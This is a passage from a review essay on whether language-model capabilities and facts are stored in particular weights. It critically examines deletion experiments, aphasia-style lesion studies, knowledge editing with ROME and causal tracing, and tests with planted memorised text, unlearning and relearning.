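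Deleting the region removed nearly all of the models' ability to solve GSM8K problems. It lowered accuracy on RACE and MMLU about as much as deleting an equal number of random weights did. Without the subtraction, deleting the top-scoring weights for mathematics destroyed performance on all three tests. In Llama-3.2-1B, the region contained 1.5 to 1.8% of the model's weights.

Christ and colleagues checked that the region mattered beyond the tests used to find it. Deleting it also removed the model's ability to solve three other sets of mathematics problems, but mostly preserved its performance on five tests of language and other reasoning.

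The random control is weak, though, because a weight scores high only if it is large or receives a strong input, and most randomly chosen weights meet neither condition. The comparison can't show whether equally high-scoring weights chosen for another task would have harmed mathematics as much. Christ and colleagues also tried eight cutoffs between 0.01% and 15% and reported the one that worked best for each model, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

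GSM8K also requires a written solution, whereas RACE and MMLU only require a choice among given answers, so a model that had lost the ability to write anything long might produce similar results. The damaged model still wrote coherent text in response to MMLU questions, which counts against this explanation, but there are only a few sample outputs.

Enlarging the weights provides better evidence, because general damage is unlikely to improve a model. Multiplying the region's weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K performance by 4 to 17% and had no meaningful effect on the other tests. Enlarging random weights also helped some models, but not consistently.

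The choice of region is reproducible, since regions found from two random sets of 100 or more samples shared about 95% of their weights. Christ and colleagues also found that the region was spread roughly evenly over the layers, and concluded that mathematical reasoning is distributed throughout a model's weights. But much of this evenness comes from the method, which takes the same percentage of top-scoring weights from every layer.

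### A coding region in three models

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, used a better control. They looked for a coding region in three models, scoring each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. They computed this score separately for ten programming languages and added up the results. They did the same for Wikipedia articles in six human languages and excluded from the coding region the weights that scored highest on these articles. Unlike Christ and colleagues, they ranked the weights of all the layers together.

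The control matched the region in the number of weights in each matrix and in the distribution of their sizes. The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require a short Python program. Python was not among the ten languages, so the region can't be tied to Python alone.

The table shows the results for a cutoff of 0.5%. After the subtraction, the region in Llama-3.1-8B contains about 24 million weights, or 0.3% of the model. HellaSwag tests common sense, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

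| Model and weights deleted | HumanEval (%) | GSM8K (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.1-8B* | | | | |
| None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| Coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| Matched control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| *Mistral-7B* | | | | |
| None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| Coding region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| Matched control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
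| *Llama-3.2-3B* | | | | |
| None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| Coding region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| Matched control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

The region is clearly necessary for passing HumanEval, and neither the number of deleted weights nor their size explains why. How specific it is depends on the model. Applying Li and Subramani's formula to each test gives the share of accuracy lost because of the choice of weights:

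| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the deletion removed most of the model's ability to do school mathematics along with its ability to code. In the other two models, deleting the region lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 7 or 8 points more than deleting the control did. Chance could account for much of that difference, because each figure comes from a single run, and Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy was lower after deleting the smallest control set (43.5%) than after deleting the next size up (52.0%).

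Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". One reason may be the choice of general text. Wikipedia articles contain little calculation or step-by-step reasoning, so subtracting the top weights for Wikipedia won't remove from the region the weights that code shares with mathematics.

The subtraction doesn't fully protect Wikipedia text either. In all three models, deleting the region raised the loss on this text four to five times as much as deleting the control did. The region leaves out only the top 0.5% of weights for Wikipedia, so it still includes a weight in the top 0.4% for code and the top 0.6% for Wikipedia. A higher cutoff can also do less harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the region for a cutoff of 0.1% raised perplexity to 15.48, while deleting the larger region for 0.25% raised it only to 13.78. Raising the cutoff adds coding weights to the region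 but also excludes more general-purpose weights, so the larger region need not contain the smaller one.

The controls measure how fragile each test is. Deleting the control weights for a 1% cutoff in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the HumanEval score from 62.8 to 47.0 and the GSM8K score from 81.5 to 62.5, but the HellaSwag score only from 78.6 to 75.8. Nobody chose those weights for their role in coding, yet a researcher who saw only these three results might conclude that they were selective for code and mathematics. One mistake can ruin a program or a calculation, while HellaSwag only requires the model to prefer the right ending to a passage.

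The coding region is therefore selective in two senses. Deleting it harms coding far more than deleting other weights of the same size does. It also harms coding more than any other task, though part of that second difference is due to the tests. Kum and colleagues did not delete a region for any other capability, so they have no double dissociation. The results also fail Shallice's comparison, because deleting the coding region did at least as much harm as the control on every test, apart from differences of less than a point on HellaSwag.

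General damage would have to be unusually uneven to eliminate Llama-3.2-3B's coding ability while leaving four fifths of its school mathematics ability. Researchers could test this by enlarging the control deletion until HumanEval accuracy reaches zero, then measuring GSM8K accuracy. If the model had lost most of its mathematics ability by then, general damage would not explain the result of deleting the coding region.

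A model that scores zero on HumanEval may still retain some of what it learned about code, because a single syntax error can make a program fail. Measuring the model's loss on existing programs would show how well it can still predict code.

### Whether the region moves after compression or fine-tuning

Engineers usually modify a model before they deploy it, so Kum and colleagues tested whether a region found before the modification still works as a target for deletion afterwards. They applied three methods of rounding weights to 4 bits and three pruning methods that each deleted 30% of the weights. In a seventh comparison, they found the region in a model with every weight fine-tuned and deleted the weights at the same positions in a model fine-tuned with LoRA.

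In all 21 combinations of model and method, deleting the old region reduced HumanEval accuracy to zero or close to it. Deleting the matched controls instead left the models with 61 to 115% of their accuracy. Yet when Kum and colleagues searched for the region again in the modified models, they recovered a median of about 60% of the old region's weights, and as few as 22% in one case. In an unmodified model, repeating the search on new text recovered at least 92.7%, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference.

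They then deleted three sets of weights separately: those shared by both regions, those only in the old region and those only in the new one. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B after rounding with the GPTQ method.

| Weights deleted | Number (millions) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.8 |
| In both regions | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Only in the old region | 6.1 | 18.9 |
| Only in the new region | 5.8 | 33.5 |

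Deleting the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 combinations, including most of those where they were the smallest set. Deleting them alone reduced the score to exactly zero in only four combinations, so the other weights usually contribute too.

Kum and colleagues conclude that a region can keep its function even when the weights that realise it change substantially. A simpler reading is that the ranking changed more than the model did. Rounding moves each weight only slightly, and pruning had zeroed at most 3.4% of the old region, so it is unsurprising that the same weights still matter. Gradients are more sensitive because they nearly cancel out in a trained model, and a small change to the weights can upset that balance.

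The separate deletions support this reading. In 12 of the 21 combinations, deleting the weights that had dropped out of the region did more harm than deleting those that had newly entered it, so the new ranking had left out weights that the modified model still depended on. Low overlap between two regions is therefore weak evidence that a capability has moved.

### Symptoms of damage to whole matrices

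*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* describes how damaged models fail, whereas accuracy on a few benchmarks shows only whether they fail. It uses symptoms adapted from the assessment of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The paper tests five models with about 1 billion weights each, zeroing 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix in one layer at a time.

The matrices were of seven kinds, four from the attention heads (query, key, value and output) and three from the feed-forward block (gate, up and down).

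The damaged models replied to 20 prompts, which included requests to describe a scene, answer questions about words and sentences, and repeat phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply showed any of 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, missing function words or endless repetition. In earlier work, the researchers had compared its judgements with those of human experts on 561 texts. The main data set contains 112,426 replies.

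| Measure | Attention damaged | Feed-forward damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one symptom | 56.8% | 59.4% |
| Average number of symptoms per reply | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| More typical symptoms | problems with fluency and the sounds of words | unclear meaning, stock phrases, drifting off topic |

The two symptom profiles differ reliably, and in the same direction in all three model families, but the differences are small. Unclear meaning, the symptom with the largest gap, was only 2.2 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage. Neither part of the model is specific to one aspect of language, and damage to either mostly produces the same symptoms in slightly different proportions.

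The symptoms also depended on the depth of the damaged layer. Damage to early layers caused most of the problems with grammar and meaning, while problems with fluency and sound peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through the model. Beyond about 70%, damaging a single layer had almost no effect on the symptoms. In a model with 7 billion weights, deleting a matrix in one layer caused no detectable symptoms. The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage reappeared only when several layers were damaged together.

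*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) argued that damaged models resemble patients with recognised types of aphasia. *Artificial Aphasias* found some resemblance but much larger differences. Repetition loops were more common in the models' replies than in the patients' texts (43.4% against 10.9%), while difficulty in finding words was less common (0.3% against 22.2%). Of 306 human texts labelled by experts, 50 matched a classical syndrome, compared with none of 255 texts from models. Some of the repetition occurred because the models always chose the most likely next word, which encourages loops.

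A lesion can also be specific to a prompt rather than to an ability. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose deletion makes a model's answers resemble a particular impairment. The researchers ran the search on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. Only one of 18 sets produced its impairment on both tasks. In seven of nine pairs, the sets for the two tasks shared some heads, but deleting only the shared heads never produced the impairment on either task.

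### Deletions in a microprocessor

All these experiments try to infer the organisation of systems that nobody fully understands, so nobody can check the answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip whose design is completely known, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this processor, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

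"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and recorded whether the console still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The numbers add up to one transistor too many.)

Jonas and Kording point out that no transistor is specialised for a game, even though the 186 transistors in the third row are, by the usual criteria, both necessary for one game and specific to it. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would even form a perfect double dissociation. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as the adders that add binary numbers, and any program can use these circuits. If only one of the three games uses a certain operation before its first frame, the transistors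 for that operation will appear specific to that game, though a fourth game might need them too.

The same could be true of a coding region. Kum and colleagues tested coding, school mathematics, common sense and predicting Wikipedia text. If some of the deleted weights track nested brackets, for example, a model might also need those weights for mathematical formulas or legal documents, which the tests don't cover.

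Jonas and Kording suggest that deletions would be more informative if the experimenter could isolate one operation, for instance by having the processor perform the same calculation at every step. This is easier in a language model than in a brain. A researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model must close a bracket, then test whether the deletion does more damage on the prompts that require it. Such pairs isolate an operation better than a comparison of coding with common sense.

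### Double dissociations in small trained networks

A microprocessor is designed, so it may be a poor guide to networks that learn. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained small networks, deleted each hidden unit in turn, and compared the resulting errors with what the units responded to in the intact network.

In the first task, a network had to copy a string of eight bits, except that it had to flip the last three if the first four were all 0 or all 1. Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each. On average, each network had 4.75 units whose deletion mainly harmed performance on the exceptions and 3.9 whose deletion mainly harmed performance on the ordinary strings. In the one network they examined in detail, the three units that responded to the exceptional patterns all caused more errors on the exceptions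 when deleted, and nearly all the units that responded to single bits caused more errors on the ordinary strings.

In the second task, networks judged logical arguments built on "if … then", "or", or "not both … and". The table shows the errors after deleting four units in two networks with different activation functions.

| Deleted unit | Errors on "if … then" | Errors on "or" | Errors on "not both" | What the unit responds to |
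|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, H5 | 192 | 0 | 0 | "if … then" and "not both" |
| Network 1, H6 | 0 | 0 | 192 | "not both" |
| Network 2, H2 | 150 | 167 | 0 | "if … then" and "or" |
| Network 2, H8 | 163 | 0 | 144 | "if … then" and "not both" |

H5 and H6 form a textbook double dissociation, with no errors on the spared problems. The errors correctly indicate the role of H6 but only half of what H5 responds to. They don't reveal its response to "not both", presumably because the other units could handle those problems without it. In the second network, the errors match the units' responses. Both units also contribute to "if … then", which would not show up if only the other two problem types were compared.

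Medler and colleagues conclude that double dissociations reflect learned specialisation, but that the two don't correspond one to one. They also report that deleting units with more variable activations caused more errors ($R^2 = 0.78$ in the network they examined in detail on the first task), and take this as further evidence of specialisation. That evidence is weaker, because fixing a highly variable unit at zero changes the network's activity more, whether or not the unit is specialised.

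### What a double dissociation is evidence for

Davies argues that double dissociations are evidence for separate components but not proof of them. Researchers infer separate components because such components best explain the results, as scientists do elsewhere, and a better explanation could always replace this one. For example, a patient known as HM could remember a short list of digits but could not form new long-term memories, while another, KF, formed long-term memories normally but could barely repeat two digits. KF's case was hard to reconcile with the then-dominant theory that everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory, so researchers came to favour theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

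A double dissociation can have other explanations. Both tasks may use the same two components, but each may rely more on a different one. There may also be no distinct components. Davies repeats an example from Shallice in which one person is blind at 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another at 15 degrees. Each can see where the other can't, but the brain doesn't have separate systems for those two angles. According to *Artificial Aphasias*, Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a neural network could produce opposite deficits without separate modules.

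In some respects, the method is better suited to networks than to patients. Researchers can make both deletions in copies of the same network, choose exactly what to delete, and repeat the experiment. They can also measure how much the rest of the network compensates for a deletion, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that the undamaged parts of the brain work as before.

But capability regions raise a problem that accidental injuries don't, because researchers select them for the same difference that the deletion is supposed to reveal. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. If each task has one small part of its own, damaging those two parts separately will still produce a perfect double dissociation. An accidental injury is unlikely to hit exactly those parts, but researchers can find them by subtracting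 one ranking from another.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Christ and colleagues started with the 15% of weights in each layer that scored highest for mathematics. They then subtracted the weights that also scored high on the comparison text, which removed more than four fifths of the set. The remaining weights are fairly specific to mathematics, but the model may still do mathematics mostly with the discarded ones.

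## Storage: from "the model needs these weights" to "the capability is in them"

The coding and mathematics regions of the previous section are necessary for a capability and, to varying degrees, specific to it. The claim that such a region *contains* the capability needs a longer argument, with four premises:

1. *Necessity*: deleting the set of weights removes the behaviour.
2. *Specificity*: the loss is not general damage.
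3. *Directness*: the set does not merely enable, route or scale a computation that other weights carry out.
4. *Content*: changing the set changes what the model knows or does, and not just whether it can use what it knows.

If all four are true, we can reasonably conclude that the set holds the content. Well-controlled deletion experiments can support necessity and specificity. They can't establish directness, because the output may fail in the same way whether the deleted weights performed the computation or only triggered it. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed were necessary and specific, yet they held no part of the game. Deletion can't establish content either, because setting a weight to zero shows how the model behaves without it, but not how the model would behave if the weight had some other value.

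### A deletion that removes a choice

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, trained small transformers to look up values in a list. Each input is a list of key-value pairs followed by a query. In the plain format, the query contains the key to look up. In the scrambled format, it contains a substitute, and the network has to reverse a fixed scrambling to find the real key. A marker indicates which format applies.

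In one network, Khemais removed a single direction from the output weights of one attention head, then also removed part of the output of the same layer's feed-forward block.

| Deleted | Plain queries | Scrambled queries |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the head | 93% wrongly unscrambled | 96% correct |
| Part of the head and of the feed-forward block | 99.7% correct | 98% wrongly read as plain |

The head helps the network tell the two formats apart. The procedure for plain queries must be stored outside the head, because the network answers almost all of these queries correctly after the larger deletion. From the first row alone, a researcher might infer that the head stores the procedure, since that deletion ruins plain queries and spares the others.

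Khemais's theory explains why losing this distinction can look like losing one skill. Suppose the network computes a score and treats the query as plain if the score is positive and as scrambled if it is negative. A plain query has the score $g_P > 0$ and a matching scrambled one has $g_S < 0$. If a deletion removes everything that distinguishes the two queries but leaves their average score unchanged, both end up with

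$$\bar{s} = \tfrac12\,(g_P + g_S)$$

With scores of 3 and −5, the average is −1, so the network treats both queries as scrambled and fails only on the plain one. With scores of 5 and −3, the average is 1, and it would fail only on the scrambled one. Which format fails depends on which one the network defaults to when it can't distinguish them, not on where it stores the procedure for the failing format.

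In this idealised model, two deletions that meet both conditions always cause the same error. The larger deletion in the real network broke one of the conditions. It shifted the average score by 6.3, enough to reverse a lean of 4.2.

Only one of Khemais's five networks showed both errors so clearly. The theory is also not yet a reliable guide to real networks, since its conditions held closely enough to guarantee a collapse in only 10% of the cases tested, while collapses occurred in 44.5%. But one clear example is enough to show that the inference from deletion to storage can fail. Another network provides a milder example. After a deletion, it still answered 57% of scrambled queries correctly, and nearly all its wrong answers were the values it would have given if the queries had been plain. It could still look up values, but it no longer reliably chose the right way to read the query.

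### Repairing the damage from a super weight

Deleting one super weight from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. Training a patch to a single row of the down-projection matrix that had contained the weight, with the rest of the damaged model frozen, brought perplexity back to 25.2 and undid 93% of the increase in loss. The patch was trained to match the intact model's predictions, using only 400 steps with two text samples each.

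The patch was nearly three times as large as the original row and pointed in a very different direction, with a cosine of 0.13 between them, so it did not simply restore the old weight. It was also spread out, and keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model considerably worse.

Before the repair, the model continued "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean", and afterwards with "Japan". Eight hundred text samples are far too few to teach a model English and geography, so the surviving weights must already have held most of that knowledge. The directness premise is therefore almost certainly false for this super weight.

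It is less clear that the patch created a new mechanism. The row it changed writes to the same stream coordinate as the deleted weight, and many different patches can produce an equally large value there. The training may therefore have rebuilt the old massive activation from other neurons. Measuring the activation after the repair would test this, and training a patch to a different row would show whether the coordinate matters.

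The damaged model did especially badly on terms such as "American lobster", "crab" and "North Sea". This is more likely because the test text, WikiText-2's validation set, begins with an article on the European lobster than because the weight serves a concept of marine life.

### Temporary and permanent damage in animals

Brain research has run into a similar problem. Williams, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, reports on experiments in which temporarily silencing a brain area disrupted learned movements in rats and song in songbirds, yet these skills recovered on their own after permanent damage to the same area. The silenced area therefore can't have been the only place that held the skill.

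One explanation is that suddenly silencing an area also disturbs the areas that normally receive its signals. If the silencing lasts, those areas can adjust. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the research, told Williams that a brief manipulation can "produce effects at a distance".

Erasing a weight resembles the temporary manipulation, even though the weight stays at zero, because the other weights don't adjust. Retraining lets them adjust, but it can also teach the skill again, so the amount of retraining matters.

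### When deletion adds a skill

If deleting weights could only remove content, it could never teach a model anything. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, found that it can. They worked on the gate matrix of each feed-forward block, which computes one of the two sums that each neuron multiplies together. They gave every weight in it a trainable score $G$, and during training multiplied the weight by

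$$\sigma(\alpha G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha G}}$$

They raised $\alpha$ as training went on, which pushed these multipliers towards 0 or 1. In the finished model, weights with a positive score keep their original values and the rest are zero.

In the main experiments, the model attempted each mathematics problem several times, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

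| Model and test | Before | Deletion only | All weights trained | Random 0.05% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 1.2 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 60.3 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics tests | 40.2 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, six mathematics tests | 49.4 | 58.5 | 58.4 | not tested |

The finished models had lost fewer than 0.05% of their weights, which is about 3 million in Llama-3-8B. Learning which weights to delete was essential, since pruning the same model with Wanda, without training, gave at most 60.7% across eight levels of sparsity. Accuracy on six other tests stayed within one point of the original in all three Llama models, whereas it fell by up to 5.4 points with other training methods.

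A drop in performance after deleting weights does not by itself show that they stored a skill. By the same reasoning, a rise would show that they stored an inability, when more plausibly they interfered with something the other weights could already nearly do. Before training, Llama-3-8B solved 53% of GSM8K problems in one randomly sampled attempt but 84% within eight attempts. Much of the gain after training therefore came from making the model reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

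This may not explain all of the gain. Within 128 attempts, the original model solved 95.3% of the problems and the trained one 99.6%. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of new capabilities. They may be right about a few problems, but a problem the original model solves once in 1,000 attempts would usually look new in this test too.

The improved skill can't be in the deleted weights, because zeros contribute nothing. The pattern of deletions holds information, about 8.4 megabytes for Llama-3-8B after compression, but it is useful only in combination with the remaining weights. In the larger models, training a random 0.05% of the weights worked about as well, so mathematical skill is not specific to the gate matrices.

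### Editing a fact

The best evidence for the content premise comes from replacing facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) cites ROME, a 2022 method that changes single facts through small edits to middle-layer feed-forward blocks. It calls this line of work strong evidence that local edits can change at least some knowledge. It also warns that facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to test, so the findings may not extend to other kinds of learning.

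Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, explain the idea behind such edits. At the last token of a subject such as "Lionel Messi", the neuron activations form a key vector $k$. The down-projection matrix $W$ turns this into a value vector $v$, which helps later layers produce the name of a club. To change the club from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami, the editor looks for a new value $v^*$ that leads to the new answer, and then for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix such that

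$$Wk = v, \qquad (W+\Delta)\,k \approx v^*$$

The smallest change that does this exactly is the rank-one matrix $\Delta = (v^*-v)\,k^{\mathsf T}/(k^{\mathsf T}k)$. ROME's formula also accounts for other subjects, to limit side effects on them. Unlike a deletion, such an edit gives the model a new answer that the researcher chose in advance.

ROME's developers chose which layer to edit by causal tracing. In this method, a researcher adds noise to the subject's name, which usually destroys the right answer. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

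$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the name lowers the probability to 0.001 without changing any weights.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers it identifies. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

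| Predictor of an edit's success | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7 |
| Tracing effect | 1.6 |
| Both | 94.8 |

Once the layer was known, tracing added almost nothing to the prediction of edit success. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including strengthening a fact and erasing it. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained, and at most 0.3 points for erasing facts. They also located facts by zeroing activations, which is closer to an erasure experiment, and the results were again almost unrelated to edit success.

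The figures in the table partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But when one layer was fine-tuned to strengthen facts, the choice of layer explained only 38.3% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain, and tracing still added only one percentage point.

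One reply, which Hase and colleagues suggest themselves, is that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact while the model runs, which may not be the best place to change it. They add that tracing helped reveal the role of feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Khemais's theory shows how two such tests can disagree. Suppose a part of the network contributes $a$ to a score on one input and $a'$ on another. Copying the part's activation from the second input to the first changes the score by $a' - a$, while deleting the part changes it by $-a$. If the score is −1, $a$ is −0.5 and $a'$ is 1, copying raises the score to 0.5 and reverses the decision, but deletion raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. In one of Khemais's networks, copying one block's output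 changed the answer in 85% of cases, but deleting weights that produce that output left most answers correct.

Another reply is that tracing may locate facts poorly. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. If tracing is this unstable, its failure to predict edits is stronger evidence against the method than against storage.

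Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is compatible with storage, but it weakens the evidence from editing, because a successful edit doesn't show where the old fact was if the new fact can override it from a different layer.

Park and Jo later found that tracing and editing roughly agree, both in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in several steps, and in comparable models that write from left to right. Both methods pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying out edits. These results are averages over many facts. A region can be a good place to edit on average even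 if tracing can't identify the best layer for a particular fact.

Their edits to one-token answers worked well in the diffusion models, but edits to longer answers often failed. The edits had been prepared on blank answers, and they stopped working once part of the answer was filled in. A model that had fully absorbed the new fact should be able to finish a half-written "Inter Miami". Preparing the edits on partly filled answers fixed much of the problem, so the first version had changed the model's response to a blank answer more than the underlying fact.

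### Edits that work in random places

A successful edit is good evidence of where a capability is located only if edits elsewhere don't work as well. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chat version of Llama-7B. They chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful direction" to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

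The simple edit may just have suited the chosen heads better, so this result didn't establish that they were special. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit worked about as well on the chosen heads as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers, and it often worked just as well on random heads.

Sixteen heads might be enough to control almost anything, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full fine-tuning, but truthfulness can't be stored exclusively in each of five different heads. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

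This result may be less damaging to claims about where facts are stored. A model can become more truthful by using what it already knows better, which a small change in many places might achieve, whereas learning a new fact requires specific information. Even so, ROME's high scores at nearly every layer of GPT-J suggest that facts can also be added in many places.

### Text planted in known weights

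Tests of localisation usually lack a correct answer, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created a known answer by planting text in weights they chose. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of a model to memorise it, updating only a random 1% or 0.1% of the columns of the down-projection matrices. They then tested whether five methods could find the neurons corresponding to those columns.

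All five did far better than chance. The best one, Hard Concrete, learns a mask that removes as many neurons as possible while preserving the sentence. When 0.1% of neurons held the sentence, the 0.5% that Hard Concrete ranked highest included over 80% of them in three of four models. A random selection of the same size would include 0.5% of them.

Chang and colleagues also tried to locate text that models had memorised in ordinary training. They didn't know in advance where this text was stored, so they deleted the neurons that each method selected and measured how many tokens of the passage the model still got right. The table shows results for GPT2-XL with 0.5% of neurons deleted.

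| How the neurons were chosen | Accuracy lost on the passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming (another learned mask) | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Deleting neurons one at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Size of activation | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learned masks probably did best because they account for joint effects, which deleting neurons one at a time misses. The damage was fairly specific, but the other passages it affected were often related. Deleting the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap. The methods may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for several related texts.

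Memorised passages also seem to be spread over many layers. Deleting neurons across all layers removed a passage much more effectively than deleting the same number from one layer. The first layer was an exception, but deleting neurons there also badly damaged the other passages.

The planted sentences show that these methods can find stored text when it is confined to a few neurons, but ordinary training doesn't confine text this way. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made the task more realistic by planting the personal details of 1,200 invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups. Training on text about each group could change only that group's own random 5% of the weights in most of the model, while training on ordinary text in the same run could change every weight.

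Boglioni and colleagues then applied three "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget chosen information, and measured whether the methods changed the right weights. Their measure is

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{planted}} > s_{\text{other}})$$

the probability that a random weight from the planted set has a higher score than a random weight from outside it, where the score $s$ reflects how unlearning changed the weight. Chance gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515, although it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. A comparison method that could change only the correct weights reached 0.915.

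So a method can suppress a memory almost completely without targeting the weights that store it. This is consistent with the earlier success with planted sentences. Hard Concrete searched for whole neurons that held one sentence, whereas the unlearning methods only had to change the model's answers, and the planted weights were scattered individually through the model's matrices.

### Relearning what a model has lost

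If deletion has really removed some content, teaching it to the model again should take about as much training as the first time. Much faster relearning suggests that part of the content, or something that helps to reconstruct it, has survived. One simple measure is the share of training saved:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{training needed to relearn}}{\text{training needed the first time}}$$

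The OLMo-1B repair is an extreme case, since 400 steps are a tiny fraction of the model's original training.

Boglioni and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the fine-tuning data did not include the missing information. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the models on questions about *other* invented people the models had memorised, then asked about 100 forgotten people up to 200 times each. Any correct email address that reappeared had to come largely from information still in the model.

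Large parts of the forgotten set returned with two of the methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Less returned with SimNPO, and the least returned with the method restricted to the correct weights. This supports the idea that changing the weights that hold a memory erases it more thoroughly than suppressing it by changing other weights.

There are exceptions. For numerical details, SimNPO was as resistant as the method with the correct weights, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. The methods also differ in how they unlearn as well as in which weights they change. Running the same algorithm on a random set of weights of equal size would show how much of the benefit comes from the location.

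### The case for storage and how to test it

A trained model's knowledge has to be in its weights, because they are all that training changes. The planted sentences show that a small set of weights can hold a particular text and that deletion-based methods can find those weights. The unlearning results suggest that changing the right weights can remove a memory more permanently. ROME shows that a small edit can replace one fact with another. At least some capabilities or facts in an ordinary model are probably at least partly local, and the persistence of coding regions after compression fits this view.

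But a set of weights can store content without holding it alone. The planted weights produce a sentence only because the rest of the model turns their output into words. A more careful claim is that the set holds what distinguishes a model with the content from an otherwise similar model without it. Four kinds of test are relevant to this claim.

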